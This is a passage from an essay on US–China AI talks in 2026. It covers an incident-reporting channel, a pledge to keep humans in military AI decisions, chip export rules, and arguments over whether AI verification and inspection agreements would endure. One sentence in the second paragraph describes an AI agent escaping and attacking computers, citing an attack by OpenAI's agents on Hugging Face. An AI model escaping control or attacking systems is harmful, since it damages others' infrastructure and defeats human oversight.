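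After a summit in Washington that September, the United States and China issued nearly identical statements on AI, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. In the statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again by November and create a channel for reporting incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

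The incident channel is a very loose form of disclosure between states. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that an AI agent had escaped and might attack its computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The warning would be in both governments' interests, so they might well send it without inspections. They would have much less reason to report an accident in a secret military project.

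US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Verifying it would be extremely hard, because the records would look the same whether a human approved every target in half a second or thought about each one.

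Neither government has publicly committed in writing to register its chips, admit inspectors, limit training or disclose its military models. The United States has meanwhile tightened its restrictions on AI chips. AsiaOne reports that new rules, issued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, also cover foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that American companies must keep their technological lead, whereas Plan A would offer China an enforced tie.

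Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The think tank IFP has recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two countries could start modestly by testing a recording device together at one ordinary data centre, which would commit neither side to a limit.

### Whether an agreement would last

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspection solves the wrong problem. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders or its relative power change. He also disputes the claim that Plan A needs no trust, because each government would have to trust the other's first count of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

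States have repeatedly withdrawn from arms control agreements or suspended their part in them. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three earlier agreements that the parties had abandoned, on medium-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

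NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues instead that Washington becomes so attached to its agreements that it is slow to call out violations and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The INF missile treaty fits this description fairly well. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it, but did not withdraw until 2019.

Supporters of inspection can answer some of these objections. The INF Treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so Russia's later violation is weak evidence that inspections fail while they are running. Governments can partly address NIPP's complaint by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, so the parties would not have to argue about what the state was hiding.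 Changes of leadership don't always make collapse more likely either. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement, and that states that expect to be deceived may accept one with intensive verification.

These replies don't refute Friedman's main point, and Plan A largely concedes it. Alexander calls the risk of collapse the most important reason not to prolong the slowdown, and wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

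An inspection agreement may be worth having even if it later collapses, because the collapse can warn the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear bases for most of three decades, and when Russia stopped cooperating, it did so publicly. A government that expelled AI inspectors would give a similar warning, but its rival would have less time to react, because the owner of a declared site with 100,000 H100s could train a model at California's threshold in about a month.
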